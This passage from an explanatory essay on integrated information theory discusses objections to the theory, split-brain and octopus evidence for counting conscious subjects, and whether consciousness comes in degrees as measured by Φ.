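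This keeps the theory viable as a hypothesis about human brains, but it is not evidence about the one-way copy. In ordinary brains, feedback occurs together with the functions it serves, such as keeping information available. Doerig and colleagues suggest that brains use feedback because it saves space and energy, since a one-way network usually needs many more neurons to do the same job. Feedback could therefore be linked with consciousness in humans without being what makes anything conscious.

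### Starting from experience

The theory's supporters also deny that a science of consciousness must rely only on outside measurements. Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021) argue in *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* that science can study subjective properties objectively, using behaviour and brain activity as tools. On this view, we know from our own case that experience exists and has certain features, and a theory should explain them.

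Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that researchers can measure experience only through reports, brain activity and the relation between them. They argue that if a system's reports can be completely independent of its experience, we can't trust reports about experience. But the theory's axioms are based on such reports, so accepting the theory would undermine the reasons for believing it. They also conclude that the theory makes consciousness epiphenomenal, meaning it has no effect on anything.

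Unfolding alone does not establish the last step. An electric motor can move a car just as a petrol engine can, but the engine is still what moves a petrol car. Likewise, the causal structure in a human brain could produce a person's reports even if a different structure could produce the same words. The worry about trust is harder to answer. Each theorist may be certain of their own experience, but they have to rely on one another's descriptions to establish that an axiom holds for everyone.

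### Computers that simulate brains

A conventional computer could simulate every neuron in a person's brain and produce the same behaviour. According to the theory, this would not make the computer conscious in the way the person is. Neurons in a brain physically affect one another, but simulated neurons are numbers in memory. The parts of the computer that physically affect one another are its transistors, whose wiring is nothing like the brain's. Because the computer's memory circuits contain feedback, it might contain many tiny complexes, according to the theory, but none would have a structure like the one that the theory identifies with the person's experience.

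*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that a system's material makes no difference to its consciousness, so a silicon chip with the same intrinsic causal structure as a biological network would have the same consciousness. Tononi and Koch accept that behaviour is a good first guide to consciousness in evolved creatures, but they don't extend this to machines built differently.

The theory has the strange implication that a plain grid of logic gates could be highly conscious while a computer that conversed as well as any person had almost no consciousness. It also implies that a computer simulation of the grid would lack the experience it attributes to the grid itself.

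Whether this is a mistake depends on whether running the right process is enough for consciousness. It is enough for addition, because a simulated calculator really does add. But a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, and a simulation could leave out consciousness in the same way.

Cerullo argues for the second view with a thought experiment. Tiny machines gradually replace a person's neurons, and each sends its signals by radio to a conventional computer, which calculates what the neuron would have done. The person's behaviour never changes. If the computer can't support consciousness, the person's experience must either vanish when one particular neuron is replaced or fade while the person keeps saying that everything is normal. Cerullo finds both outcomes implausible.

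A supporter of the theory could accept either. Exclusion already allows a small change in wiring to shift consciousness suddenly from one set of units to another. Cerullo assumes that people would notice their experience fading, but the ability to notice might fade with it. As with the grid, much depends on how far we trust our intuitions about unfamiliar systems, although here the question is whether integration is necessary rather than sufficient.

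### Another job for integration

In *The integrated information theory of consciousness*, Merker, Williford and Rudrauf (2021) offer a different explanation of why integration and consciousness go together. They argue that Φ measures how effectively a network with specialised parts spreads information through the whole. In their view, the cortex combines differentiation with integration because this serves a particular function, and the theory's equation of that function with consciousness is a functional misattribution. Their examples of other systems that combine the two include electrical power grids, networks of genes that regulate one another, and some circuit boards.

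Such a mistake could survive a lot of testing. Fuel consumption rises and falls with a car's speed on the motorway, so someone who had only watched moving cars might conclude that speed is the burning of fuel. A parked car with its engine running would disprove this, because it burns fuel without moving. Similarly, high integration might track consciousness across waking, sleep and anaesthesia because a conscious brain needs to spread information efficiently. A power grid could then be highly integrated without having any experience.

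Anyone can see that the parked car is not moving, but nobody can independently check whether the power grid is conscious. So the examples don't refute the theory any more decisively than Tononi's grid does. The objection is more useful as a rival explanation of the evidence from brains. If integration serves another function, we would expect the PCI results even if consciousness is something else. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would need cases in which either that function or consciousness is present without the other, and brains may not provide any.

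### Whether the theory is scientific

In September 2023, an open letter called integrated information theory pseudoscience. According to SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *Integrated information theory as pseudoscience?* (2023), Stephen Fleming had just criticised how the science media portrayed the first results of the Cogitate experiment. The dispute continued in academic papers in 2025.

The complaint about the media was reasonable because the experiment hardly tested the theory's mathematical core, but exaggerating a result doesn't make the theory unscientific.

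Critics also object that the theory implies consciousness in simple physical systems, perhaps throughout nature. Merker and colleagues call this a departure from science as we know it. The 2026 review replies that every account of how consciousness fits into the physical world has implausible implications. This is a fair answer to the charge of pseudoscience, because an implausible claim can still be investigated, but it doesn't make the claim more likely to be true.

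The most serious charge is that nobody can test the core of the theory. One reason for thinking so is the unfolding argument, and another is that version 4.0 gives a brain no definite Φ. Closer To Truth's *critiques of integrated information theory* responds that such difficulties don't automatically disqualify a theory. It compares integrated information theory with the multiverse idea in cosmology, but adds that the multiverse idea has more independent support.

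"Pseudoscience" is still a poor description of the theory. Researchers can test many of its claims about brains, as they did in the Cogitate experiment, though they currently cannot test its claims about grids and computers.

The theory predicts that silent neurons and blocked neurons contribute differently to experience, and this prediction comes closest to testing its core. Researchers could try to block neurons that were already silent and ask the person whether anything changed. But if those neurons would have stayed silent anyway, blocking them does not change any of the activity that produces the person's answer, so the answer should be the same whether or not the experience changed. If the answer did change, activity somewhere in the brain must have changed too, and rival theories could use that activity to explain the difference.

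## Partly integrated systems: split brains, octopuses and groups

Influence spreads through every part of Aaronson's decoding circuit, while the photodiodes in a camera don't affect one another at all. Many systems lie between these extremes, with dense connections within each part and few between parts. For these systems, a theory of consciousness has to determine whether there is any experience and how many subjects, or things that have experiences, there are.

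To see how integrated information theory does this, imagine a system with two halves, each with a φs of 5 ibits. A strong link joins them, and the whole has a φs of 6 ibits. An engineer then gradually weakens the link without changing anything inside the halves.

| Link | φs of the whole | φs of each half | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength | 6 | 5 | One |
| Weaker | 5.1 | 5 | One |
| Slightly weaker still | 4.9 | 5 | Two |
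| Removed | 0 | 5 | Two |

Exclusion allows only the set with the highest φs among overlapping sets to be conscious, so the whole is the only subject until its φs falls below 5, when each half becomes a subject. A fall from 5.1 to 4.9 therefore changes the number of subjects from one to two, while an equal fall from 5.3 to 5.1 does not. The highest φs in the system declines smoothly from 6 to 5 and then stays there. Φ may jump, however, because distinctions and relations that span both halves no longer count once the whole is not a complex.

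Koch applied the same reasoning to the human brain in an abstract for *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), a Cognitive Neuroscience Society symposium on split-brain patients. The brain's two hemispheres communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres (Fernandez, *New findings in split-brain science*, 2025). Koch predicts that as a surgeon cuts through the bundle, severing a few more fibres will at some point turn one mind into two.

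### Cutting the corpus callosum

Surgeons occasionally cut the corpus callosum to treat severe epilepsy. Each hemisphere sees the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left hemisphere can speak. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a classic test in which "hot" appears on a patient's left and "dog" on the right. The patient reports seeing only "dog", but the left hand draws a fire. Touch gives similar results. Fernandez explains that a patient with closed eyes can't name a comb in the left hand, but will run it through their hair if asked to use it.

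These tests suggest that the patient's head contains two subjects, only one of whom can talk. But outside the laboratory, patients usually behave like anyone else and say they feel the same as before the operation.

Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the two-subject view in *Split brain* (2017), a study of two patients with complete cuts. As in earlier studies, neither patient could compare things on the left of the visual field with those on the right, but both knew when something had appeared anywhere in it. Edward de Haan, one of the researchers, adds in a Cognitive Neuroscience Society abstract that they also recognised its location, orientation and identity well above chance, whether they answered with either hand or aloud. This was also true when they felt confident, so they were probably not just guessing. De Haan concludes that the operation splits perception but does not necessarily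 create two conscious agents.

Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, reply that two cooperating subjects could give the same answers. One hemisphere might pass hints to the other through tiny movements of the eyes or face (cross-cueing). In an earlier study, a patient called LB correctly named digits from 2 to 9 shown on his left, but he took longer to name larger ones. He said he had counted silently until one "stood out". The operation also spares connections deep in the brain, which could carry rough information about location, and either hemisphere may be able to point with either hand.

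Cooperation between the hemispheres can easily look like integration, as it did in another patient, JW. When he saw "bow" on one side and "arrow" on the other, his left hand drew a bow and arrow. When he saw "hot" and "dog", the hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never the food. Apparently each hemisphere had contributed its own drawing, and neither had combined the words.

Volz and colleagues also describe the 2017 results differently from de Haan. They write that when information had to cross between hemispheres, the patient could report where something was but not what it was. This would fit cross-cueing, because a rough location takes less information to convey than an identity. Response times could help show whether patients were cross-cueing, since passing hints takes time. Pinto's group found no significant difference in response times between the hands when patients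 pointed, but one hemisphere may have controlled both hands. That could not explain the spoken answers, and the group did not report times for those.

Neuroscience News' *Split Brain Does Not Lead to Split Consciousness* gives Pinto's estimate that the hemispheres exchange perhaps 1 bit per second. At that rate, it would take two seconds to convey which quarter of the visual field contained a flash. If a patient names the correct quarter aloud sooner than that, the estimate is too low, because the information has to reach the speech areas whether the patient's brain contains one conscious subject or more. Accurate spoken answers therefore show that some information crosses between the hemispheres, but they don't establish that one subject experiences both sides.

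The evidence for two subjects has a similar weakness. Volz and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment in which split-brain patients searched a display about twice as fast when it was divided between the two sides, while other people searched no faster. This shows that the hemispheres can search independently, but even a healthy brain runs many independent processes unconsciously. The right hemisphere's ability to match pictures to words and to related objects is stronger evidence. If relating objects requires awareness, as the experiments by Palgi and colleagues suggest, the right hemisphere is probably conscious, though it could still belong to the same subject as the left.

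### Patients with a few remaining fibres

Bekir and colleagues tested four patients in Germany. Surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum in three of them, NR, TJ and LJ. In the fourth, BT, they had to stop early and left about 1 centimetre of the splenium, the rear end of the corpus callosum. In one test, an experimenter touched a finger of a blindfolded patient, who then indicated the same place on that hand or the matching place on the other. In another, the patient named objects by touch.

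| Patient | Fibres left | Touch, same hand | Touch, opposite hand | Objects named, left hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| NR | None | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 5 |
| TJ | None | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 1 |
| LJ | None | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

The researchers had expected only visual information to cross between BT's hemispheres, but he showed no sign of disconnection in any test. TJ insisted that she felt nothing when she held an object in her left hand, yet she could use that hand to show where the experimenter had touched it.

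Some of the differences are less clear than they seem. Bekir and colleagues treat NR's three correct names out of five as no better than guessing (p = 0.058) and BT's four out of five as a success, although the scores differ by only one object. They also tested BT six to seven years after his operation but the others after only 6 to 34 months, so BT's brain had much longer to reorganise. The patients in the 2017 study had also had many years to adapt, so the results from NR, TJ and LJ don't refute that study. Michael Miller, who worked with Bekir, reports in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society abstracts that some of the new patients also did a version of Pinto's task while a camera tracked their eyes. They showed no sign of unified control, but the abstract gives no figures.

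Brain scans are consistent with BT's behaviour. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues examined how closely activity in one hemisphere followed activity in the other. A complete cut of the corpus callosum greatly disrupted these correlations, but a partial cut left them largely normal, even when only 1 centimetre remained. According to Fernandez, the researchers found hints that signals had taken unusual routes from the front of BT's brain to the back, where they might have crossed to the other hemisphere.

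Correlations can also come from a shared source. A 2024 Cognitive Neuroscience Society abstract describes patients with complete cuts whose visual areas seemed linked across the hemispheres when their eyes were open, but not when their eyes were closed. Both hemispheres were probably responding to the same surroundings. A later abstract for the same society describes a study of this effect in which eight patients, six with complete cuts and two with partial ones, watched a film. BT's case is more convincing because his answers show that information crossed between the hemispheres.

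Koch regards BT as one subject and each patient with a complete cut as two, which he argues supports integrated information theory. But nobody has calculated φs for these patients or watched one pass through the predicted point. Workspace theory could also explain the contrast, if a small bundle of fibres is enough to carry a broadcast. Bekir and colleagues also discuss earlier patients who kept part of the splenium and could transfer some kinds of information but not others. One of them, JKN, may have had fewer fibres left than BT, and researchers probably tested him within a year of surgery. His case suggests that abilities can separate one at a time. The number of subjects could still change suddenly, but behaviour may not reveal when.

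### One subject, two subjects or partial unity

Researchers could agree on what information crosses between the hemispheres and still disagree about how many subjects there are. In *Counting subjects*, Gottlieb and Fischer (2024) explain why by distinguishing two kinds of unity. Two experiences have access unity if a person can use their contents together in speech, reasoning and action. They have phenomenal unity if there is something it is like to have them together, beyond what each is like on its own. Someone in a jazz club who smells cigar smoke while listening to a piano normally has both kinds. A split-brain patient who sees "hot" and "dog" but never thinks of a hot dog lacks access unity, and the dispute is whether the patient also lacks phenomenal unity.

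| Reading | Experience of the two words | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One subject | The patient sees both together but cannot combine them | The patient reports only one |
| Two subjects | One subject sees "hot" and the other sees "dog" | The patient usually acts and feels like one person |
| Partial unity | Each word is unified with a third experience, but not with the other word | It is unclear who has the third experience |

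Ordinary perception gives the one-subject reading some support. When people follow several moving objects, each hemisphere seems to track the objects in one half of the visual field independently, yet people see all of them at once. One subject may therefore be able to experience the results of two processes that are not integrated with each other. But people with intact brains can report seeing objects on both sides, while a split-brain patient may deny it.

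Gottlieb and Fischer take a more systematic argument for two subjects from the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter. Some patients lose an entire hemisphere to surgery and remain conscious. Everything in a split-brain patient except the left hemisphere is physically just like a person who has lost that hemisphere, and the same holds for the right. So each of these two systems has what it takes to be conscious. As Schechter recognises, this doesn't prove that they are two subjects, because they overlap and might interact enough to form one. That conclusion also requires evidence that their experiences lack phenomenal unity, and the principle that experiences without it belong to different subjects.

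Partial unity would conflict with that principle. Suppose a patient sees "hot" with the right hemisphere and "dog" with the left, while both hemispheres contribute to a single feeling of hunger. The hunger is unified with each word, but the words are not unified with each other. If the hunger has only one subject, that subject must see both words, because each is unified with the hunger, yet does not experience them together. The alternative is that the hunger belongs to two subjects, as one wall can belong to two houses.

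People often find partial unity impossible to imagine, but that is weak evidence against it. Each perspective would contain only one of the words, so nobody would experience the gap between them. A harder problem is distinguishing partial unity from two subjects who each feel their own hunger instead of sharing one feeling, because the patient would behave the same way in both cases.

Integrated information theory has to reject partial unity if partial unity means that two conscious sets of units overlap. Under the theory's exclusion postulate, a unit deep in the brain can belong to the left complex, the right complex or neither, but not to both. The two subjects could have similar feelings of hunger, but they could not share a single feeling.

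### Octopus arms

Some animals may be only partly integrated even without surgery. Birds have nothing like a corpus callosum. An octopus's brain connects to a ring of nerves around the top of its arms, but the two work somewhat independently. Gottlieb and Fischer quote a 2020 paper in which Jonathan Birch and colleagues ask whether each bird might be a pair of subjects, and whether an octopus might have two conscious perspectives or even nine.

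We can't answer this from anatomy alone, since BT's remaining fibres looked far too few for his two hemispheres to work together normally. Gottlieb and Fischer also argue that Schechter's reasoning does not apply to the octopus. It works for humans because we know that some people with one hemisphere are clearly conscious. We have no comparable reason to believe that an octopus's arm would be conscious without the rest of the animal.

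Gottlieb and Fischer propose asking questions about the octopus in a different order, starting with whether an arm has a mind of its own and then whether any of its mental states are conscious. Both steps require controversial assumptions. An arm that explores a crevice and grips a crab might have something like beliefs and goals, or it might just be carrying out a complicated reflex. Even if it has a mind, all its mental states could be unconscious. Sidney Carls-Diamante has argued that octopuses contain several subjects, but Gottlieb and Fischer are unpersuaded because she does not defend such assumptions well enough. They think starting with the mind could succeed with better evidence.

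Theories of consciousness give different criteria for counting the subjects in an octopus. Under integrated information theory, there is one subject if the whole nervous system has the highest φs, and there could be nine if the brain and each arm score higher than any larger set that includes them. The whole octopus could not then be a tenth. Under workspace theory, an arm would need its own workspace to be a subject, so skilful local control would not be enough. The number could matter morally, because harming an animal with nine subjects might harm all nine.

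### Groups and artificial systems

Two people in conversation are also partly integrated, since each affects what the other thinks and says. But speech is a very weak link compared with the connections inside a brain, so the pair has a much lower φs than either person. *Consciousness* therefore says that groups of individuals are not conscious, but integrated information theory does not rule out group consciousness in principle. In the reverse of Koch's prediction, if surgeons could join two brains with more and more fibres, the φs of the pair might eventually exceed that of each brain, and two subjects would become one.

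The theory does rule out a conscious group whose members are also conscious. Suppose each neuron in a person's brain contained a tiny creature doing the neuron's usual job, and every creature had a higher φs than the whole brain. The person would talk and act as before, but according to the theory, only the creatures would be conscious. It is hard to see why the creatures' inner lives should stop the person from being conscious when the neurons still affect one another in the same way.

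There is a good reason for exclusion, though. Leaving any one neuron out of a human brain gives a slightly different set, so there are as many of these sets as there are neurons. Nearly all of them would be highly integrated, and without some rule each might count as a subject with almost the same experience. A weaker rule could prevent this by choosing only among sets that share most of their units. It would still allow a conscious group to have conscious members, because each member is a tiny part of the group. But the theory would then need to explain how much two sets must overlap before only one of them can be conscious.

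Schwitzgebel argued in 2026 that artificial systems need not have unified experience. Human brains are a poor guide here, because engineers can connect parts in ways that no brain does. For example, they could build two robots with separate cameras and separate workspaces but one shared module for processing sound. If a workspace is enough for consciousness, a sound could be experienced together with the first robot's view and also with the second's, although the two views were never experienced together. This would be either partial unity or two subjects with matching experiences of the sound. Asking the robots would not settle which, because each could report only the sound and its own view.

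### Separate streams in an ordinary brain

O'Brien and Opie (1998), in *The disunity of consciousness*, disagree with the assumption in most of this debate that a person with an intact brain has one unified experience. They think consciousness is more like a music recording in which each instrument has its own track, and the tracks sound like one piece when played together. They compare Baars's theory, in which a central process combines many contents into one experience, to recording a whole band onto a single track through one microphone.

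On their view, each stream becomes conscious where the brain processes it, without being sent anywhere else. The onlooker watching the ball has a visual consciousness and a separate auditory one. These are unified only because their contents agree, for example when the thud seems to come from where the ball lands.

Part of their evidence comes from brain damage. Semir Zeki describes a woman who could no longer see motion, so that the tea she was pouring looked frozen. Her perception of other visual features seemed normal, and she could still perceive movement by touch and hearing. The damage had apparently removed one conscious stream and left the rest. However, O'Brien and Opie accept that the same loss would occur if consciousness depended on a central process and the damaged area had stopped sending it information.

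They therefore put more weight on incoherent experiences. People recovering from damage to the primary visual cortex may at first see motion with no shape or colour, and later see colours not attached to any object. A man named Michael felt shapes when he tasted food, but saw nothing where he felt them. If one process made contents conscious by fitting them together into a coherent whole, such experiences should not occur.

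This is a good objection to any theory that makes coherence a condition of consciousness. It is weaker against a workspace that can hold features without merging them, as Dehaene's recordings from monkeys suggest it can. Such a workspace could make a colour and a movement available together even if the brain had failed to assign them to the same object.

O'Brien and Opie also argue that the parts of experience are independent because we can lose one and keep the others. If the onlooker closes their eyes, the ball disappears but the thud remains. But the onlooker may still have experienced the sight and the sound together, even though they can occur separately. In the jazz club, the smell and the music seem to be present in one experience. O'Brien and Opie suggest that people feel like single subjects because of the story they tell about themselves, or because all the senses present the world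 from the same point of view. Either could explain why the smell and the music seem to belong to the same person, but neither explains as well why they seem to occur together.

If O'Brien and Opie are right, consciousness does not require integration between streams, although each stream might still need internal integration. Cutting the corpus callosum would then make it harder to keep already separate streams consistent with one another, rather than split one consciousness into two.

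## Whether more integration means more consciousness

Even if we knew how many subjects a brain contained, we could still ask how conscious each one was. If one subject has a single hemisphere and another has a whole brain, the whole brain presumably has more integrated information, and one might conclude that its subject is more conscious. On this view, consciousness depends on integration, and integration comes in degrees, so consciousness must too.

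More integration need not mean more consciousness if integration is only a necessary condition for it. A plane needs speed to take off, and speed comes in degrees, but a faster plane is not more airborne than a slower one. If consciousness is identical to an amount of integrated information, then more integration does mean more consciousness. But version 4.0 of integrated information theory identifies an experience with a whole causal structure, and then adds up the values in that structure to get Φ. Someone could identify a novel with a sequence of words without thinking that a longer novel is more of a novel. The theory therefore needs a further argument that Φ measures how much consciousness there is, and not just how much an experience contains.

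### Points of view

The philosophers Tim Bayne and Jakob Hohwy and the neuroscientist Adrian Owen argued in 2016 that the idea of levels of consciousness is a mistake. They hold that being conscious means having a subjective point of view, which a creature either has or doesn't have.

Lee replies in *Degrees of Consciousness* with the example of mass, which everything either has or lacks but which still comes in degrees. The example shows that the argument is invalid, but not that points of view come in degrees. A woman with five children is not more of a mother than a woman with one. Having a point of view could be like being a mother, as the objection assumes, or like having mass, as the reply assumes.

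Part of the disagreement may be about what "consciousness" refers to. In *The Light & the Room*, Lee discusses the common metaphor of a light being on inside a conscious creature. "Consciousness" could mean the light, which is whatever makes the creature feel some way at all, or the lit room, which is what it feels like to be that creature. A room can have more furniture without a brighter light. Bayne and colleagues' objection is most convincing if "consciousness" means the light. Φ adds up the parts of a causal structure, so it seems closer to a measure of the room's contents.

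They also object that being conscious of more things is not the same as being more conscious. An onlooker wearing earplugs misses the thud of the ball, but it would be odd to say that the earplugs made the onlooker less conscious. Comparing consciousness with mass doesn't answer this objection, but the objection only rules out measuring consciousness by counting what someone is conscious of. Consciousness could still come in degrees, just as wealth does even though a person with more coins is not always richer. The objection is a bigger problem for a measure that goes up whenever an experience gains another part.

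### Ranking some states but not others

Finally, Bayne and colleagues point out that some global states of consciousness may have no overall ranking. It is hard to say whether a dreamer is more or less conscious than someone under light sedation. If consciousness had levels, the dreamer would have to be at a higher level, a lower level or the same one.

Lee answers with the example of two suitcases, which may have no overall ranking in size even though a steamer trunk is bigger than both. The same could be true of global states if we rated each one on how detailed its contents are and on how much the person can do with them, such as remember them or act on them.

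| State | Detail | Use | Average | Average if detail counts three times as much | Average if use counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid dream | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Light sedation | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Just coming round from an anaesthetic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The dream and the light sedation each score higher than the third state on both measures, so they rank above it whatever the weights. Their order relative to each other depends on how much each score counts. With equal weights they tie, which is different from having no ranking. If they were tied, making the dream slightly more vivid, at (3.1, 1), would rank it above light sedation. If there is no fact about the right weights, the more vivid dream ranks above the original but still has no ranking against light sedation.

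Mathematicians call an ordering like this partial. Some states can still be more conscious than others, so Lee's reply succeeds against the claim that such comparisons never make sense. But the reply doesn't help Φ much, because Φ is a single number and any two numbers have an order. If consciousness is only partially ordered, a measure that ranks every pair of systems must sometimes show a difference in consciousness that doesn't exist.

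### The word "conscious"

Lee and Mankowitz (2026), in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, reject some philosophers' view that "more conscious" is meaningless when the word refers to having experience. They argue that "conscious" sometimes functions as a minimal-standard gradable adjective, like "wet". Any water at all makes a towel wet, but another towel can be wetter. "Tall" works differently, because everyone has some height and a person counts as tall only by exceeding a standard that changes with context. If "conscious" is like "wet", a creature with the faintest experience is conscious, and another creature can still be more conscious.

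An obvious difficulty is that the phrase "what it is like" doesn't easily allow for degrees. Nobody would say that there is more something it is like to be a dog than to be a fly. Lee and Mankowitz discuss this objection and accept that they must explain why competent speakers have doubted that "conscious" is gradable. But awkward phrasing is weak evidence, since bricks have more mass than feathers even though "a brick more has mass than a feather" is not good English.

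The grammar of a word also can't tell us much about the property it names. Readers of a ghost story can understand that one house is more haunted than another, even if no real house is haunted. So if Lee and Mankowitz are right, we can sensibly ask whether some creatures are more conscious than others, but we need a theory of consciousness to answer.

### Three conditions on a degree of consciousness

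Many properties of a conscious brain come in degrees, including its temperature, and most of them are not degrees of consciousness. Lee therefore analyses what a property would need in order to qualify. His analysis has three conditions, which come to roughly this:

- **Threshold:** a thing is conscious if and only if its value is above a certain point.
- **Difference:** when two conscious things have different values, they differ in consciousness itself.
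- **Similarity:** the closer two values are, the more alike the two things are in respect of consciousness.

The number of a woman's children meets the threshold condition for being a mother, since she is a mother if and only if the number is above zero. It fails the difference condition, because a second child doesn't change whether or how she is a mother. The similarity condition excludes scrambled scales. If someone labelled objects of 1, 2 and 3 kilograms with the numbers 7, 3 and 6, different labels would correspond to different masses, but the labels would place the 1-kilogram object closer to the 3-kilogram object than to the 2-kilogram one.

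In integrated information theory, φs fails the threshold condition because of exclusion. A set of units is not conscious if a smaller set within it has a higher φs, while an isolated system with a much lower φs would be conscious. Φ avoids this problem because the theory assigns it only to complexes, all of which are conscious.

The difference condition is less straightforward. Two systems with different values of Φ must have different causal structures, so according to the theory they have different experiences. But seeing red and seeing green are also different experiences, and nobody thinks either involves more consciousness than the other. To meet the condition, the theory's defenders need to show that a difference in Φ is a difference in the amount of consciousness.

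We can't easily check whether two systems are similarly conscious either. The ring of six copying units has a Φ of 7.65 ibits, and the two coin counters have 3.64 and 21.01. If Φ measures how conscious a system is, the ring should be closer to the first counter than to the second. Nobody could check this without already knowing, independently of Φ, what the amount of consciousness is.

In workspace theory, the natural candidate for a measure of integration is breadth of broadcast, or how many systems can use a content. A content that reaches only one system is not broadcast, so the threshold must be above one, but the theory doesn't specify the number. If a content normally reaches ten systems and a stroke cuts off the one for speech, the content becomes slightly less conscious on the view that being conscious just is being available to other systems. But if being conscious only requires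 passing the threshold, and nine systems are enough, the content is as conscious as before, just as a bill that passes with 90 votes is no more a law than one that passes with 51. Workspace theorists could consistently hold either view.

Carruthers writes in *The Negative Semantic Argument* that broadcast in humans is all-or-nothing, because neural activity either reaches the threshold for ignition or doesn't. That would explain a sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious contents. But contents above the boundary could still differ in how widely they are broadcast, so consciousness could begin suddenly and still come in degrees.

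Someone can also accept that consciousness involves integration but use a different criterion for which systems are conscious. In *Consciousness* (2015), Jakub Jonkisz agrees that all conscious states are integrated and differentiated, and that consciousness comes in degrees, but he finds it counterintuitive that even a photodiode would have a tiny amount. He therefore limits consciousness to systems whose information is private to them and has been shaped by evolution and social life. On this view, a highly integrated grid would not be conscious, although integration might still help measure how conscious an animal is.

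Lee concludes that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory is true, and that most theories imply that it does. The conclusion is modest, because even if breadth of broadcast and Φ each measure degrees of consciousness under their own theories, they could rank the same two creatures in opposite orders.

### An amount of what?

Pautz (2019), in *What is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness?*, asks what the theory claims, leaving aside whether it is true. If a person's Φ halves when they get drunk, the theory implies that their level of consciousness halves too. To test this, we would need to understand what halving that level means independently of the theory, just as people could tell hot from cold before physicists explained heat by the motion of molecules. Without that understanding, Pautz says, the theory might as well be about an undefined property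 of a person's consciousness, such as its "bling-value".

He doesn't deny that experiences vary in degree, but he objects that they vary in several ways and that none of the obvious ones fits what the theory's supporters have written.

| Possible meaning | Example of a difference | Why Pautz rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | A rock concert and a barely audible noise | Tononi says that someone staring at a blank wall can be highly conscious |
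| Complexity | A street in Paris and a smell of mint | The blank wall again, since the experience has little in it |
| Determinacy | A tomato straight ahead and one at the edge of vision | An experience can be only so precise, but Φ has no upper limit |
| Access | How much of an experience reaches working memory | Access has a maximum too, and a grid of logic gates has no memory or reasoning to provide it |
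| Repertoire | The range of experiences open to an adult and to a newborn | Drowsy people keep their repertoire but supposedly have a lower level |

Repertoire is the most promising of these, because there is no limit to how many different experiences a system could have. Tononi wrote in 2008 that consciousness "increases in proportion to a system's repertoire of discriminable states". Pautz objects with the case of someone who loses their sense of smell while looking at a white screen. They now have fewer possible experiences, so on Tononi's view their level of consciousness should fall. Yet the screen could look exactly the same, and the person might notice nothing.

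A supporter of the theory could deny that the experience stays the same. The theory already implies that blocking a silent neuron changes a person's experience, so losing the neurons for smell could change how the screen looks. But people can lose their sense of smell and apparently go on seeing as before. The supporter would have to say that these people's experience has changed without their noticing, which makes it harder to use anyone's experience to test the theory.

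Pautz's point about drowsiness is weaker. He assumes that drowsy people could have all the experiences that alert people have, because their senses still work. That may be true over an afternoon, but Tononi's definition concerns the repertoire of states available to the brain at a given moment, and drowsiness might reduce it.

Pautz also considers whether "level" refers to a dimension we cannot recognise. People who were blind except for occasionally seeing one shade of red would know that shade but have no idea that colour varies. Perhaps we are similarly stuck at one level of consciousness, and only systems with very different values of Φ have other levels. But Tononi and Koch say that our own level changes with age, drowsiness and alcohol, so we should be able to recognise at least some of the differences.

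Even if we agreed on what "more conscious" means, we could still ask whether Φ measures how much more conscious one system is than another, or only which is more conscious. The finishing order of a race shows who was faster, but not by how much. Finishing times also show that one runner took, say, twice as long as another. Φ resembles finishing times because it has a zero and its ratios seem to mean something. Pautz notes that Aaronson's objection, that the theory makes his circuit billions of times more conscious than a person, depends on reading Φ this way. Tononi did not dispute this in his reply.

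The evidence doesn't support these ratios. Albantakis and colleagues' six-unit lattice has about 880 times as much Φ as the ring (6,747 ibits against 7.65). If the amount of consciousness were the base-2 logarithm of Φ instead, the lattice would have only about 4.3 times as much consciousness as the ring. Both scales rank all systems with a Φ above 1 ibit in the same order. Experiments on sleep and anaesthesia show at most which of two states has more consciousness, so they can't show which scale is right.

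We know what a ratio means for some quantities, such as weight, because we can combine things: ten one-kilogram bricks balance a ten-kilogram block. We can't do this with consciousness, since ten people in a room don't make one person who is ten times as conscious. Ratios of other quantities can rest on judgement. Researchers construct scales of loudness by asking listeners when one tone sounds twice as loud as another. People might likewise rate their level of consciousness as a sedative wears off, but the drug would be impairing their ability to judge and remember their own state.

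A defender's best answer is probably that the amount of consciousness is the amount of structure in an experience, so "ten times as conscious" would mean having ten times as much structure. This answer is more natural in version 4.0 than in the versions Pautz discusses, because Φ now adds up all the distinctions and relations in a complex. It also helps with the blank wall, because the many related locations Tononi finds in that experience count as structure even though nothing stands out.

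This at least gives the claim a meaning, but we have no idea how to count the distinctions and relations in our own experience. The defender would need a way to estimate the structure of an experience from what people report, without calculating Φ first. The defender would also need a reason to weight distinctions and relations equally when adding them, since another weighting could produce different ratios and sometimes a different order.

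### Profiles of global states

Bayne, Hohwy and Owen propose replacing levels of consciousness with several dimensions. Some dimensions concern content, such as how precise an experience is, or whether a person recognises whole objects as well as colours and edges. Others concern function, such as whether the person can use what they experience to reason, speak, form memories or control their attention. A global state of consciousness is a region in the space defined by these dimensions, and a drug or an injury can move a person along one dimension but not the others.

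This proposal explains why a single number can still be useful in a hospital. Alert wakefulness is higher than deep anaesthesia on almost every dimension, as (3, 3) is higher than (0, 0), so nearly any sensible measure will rank them correctly. PCI's success with such states is little help in comparing states that are high on one dimension and low on another. Casali and colleagues' dreamer, for example, scored higher than any of their lightly sedated volunteers. If PCI measured the level of consciousness, the dreamer would be more conscious than all of them. On Bayne and colleagues' view, the higher score means only that the dreamer's cortex responded to the pulse in a more complex way.

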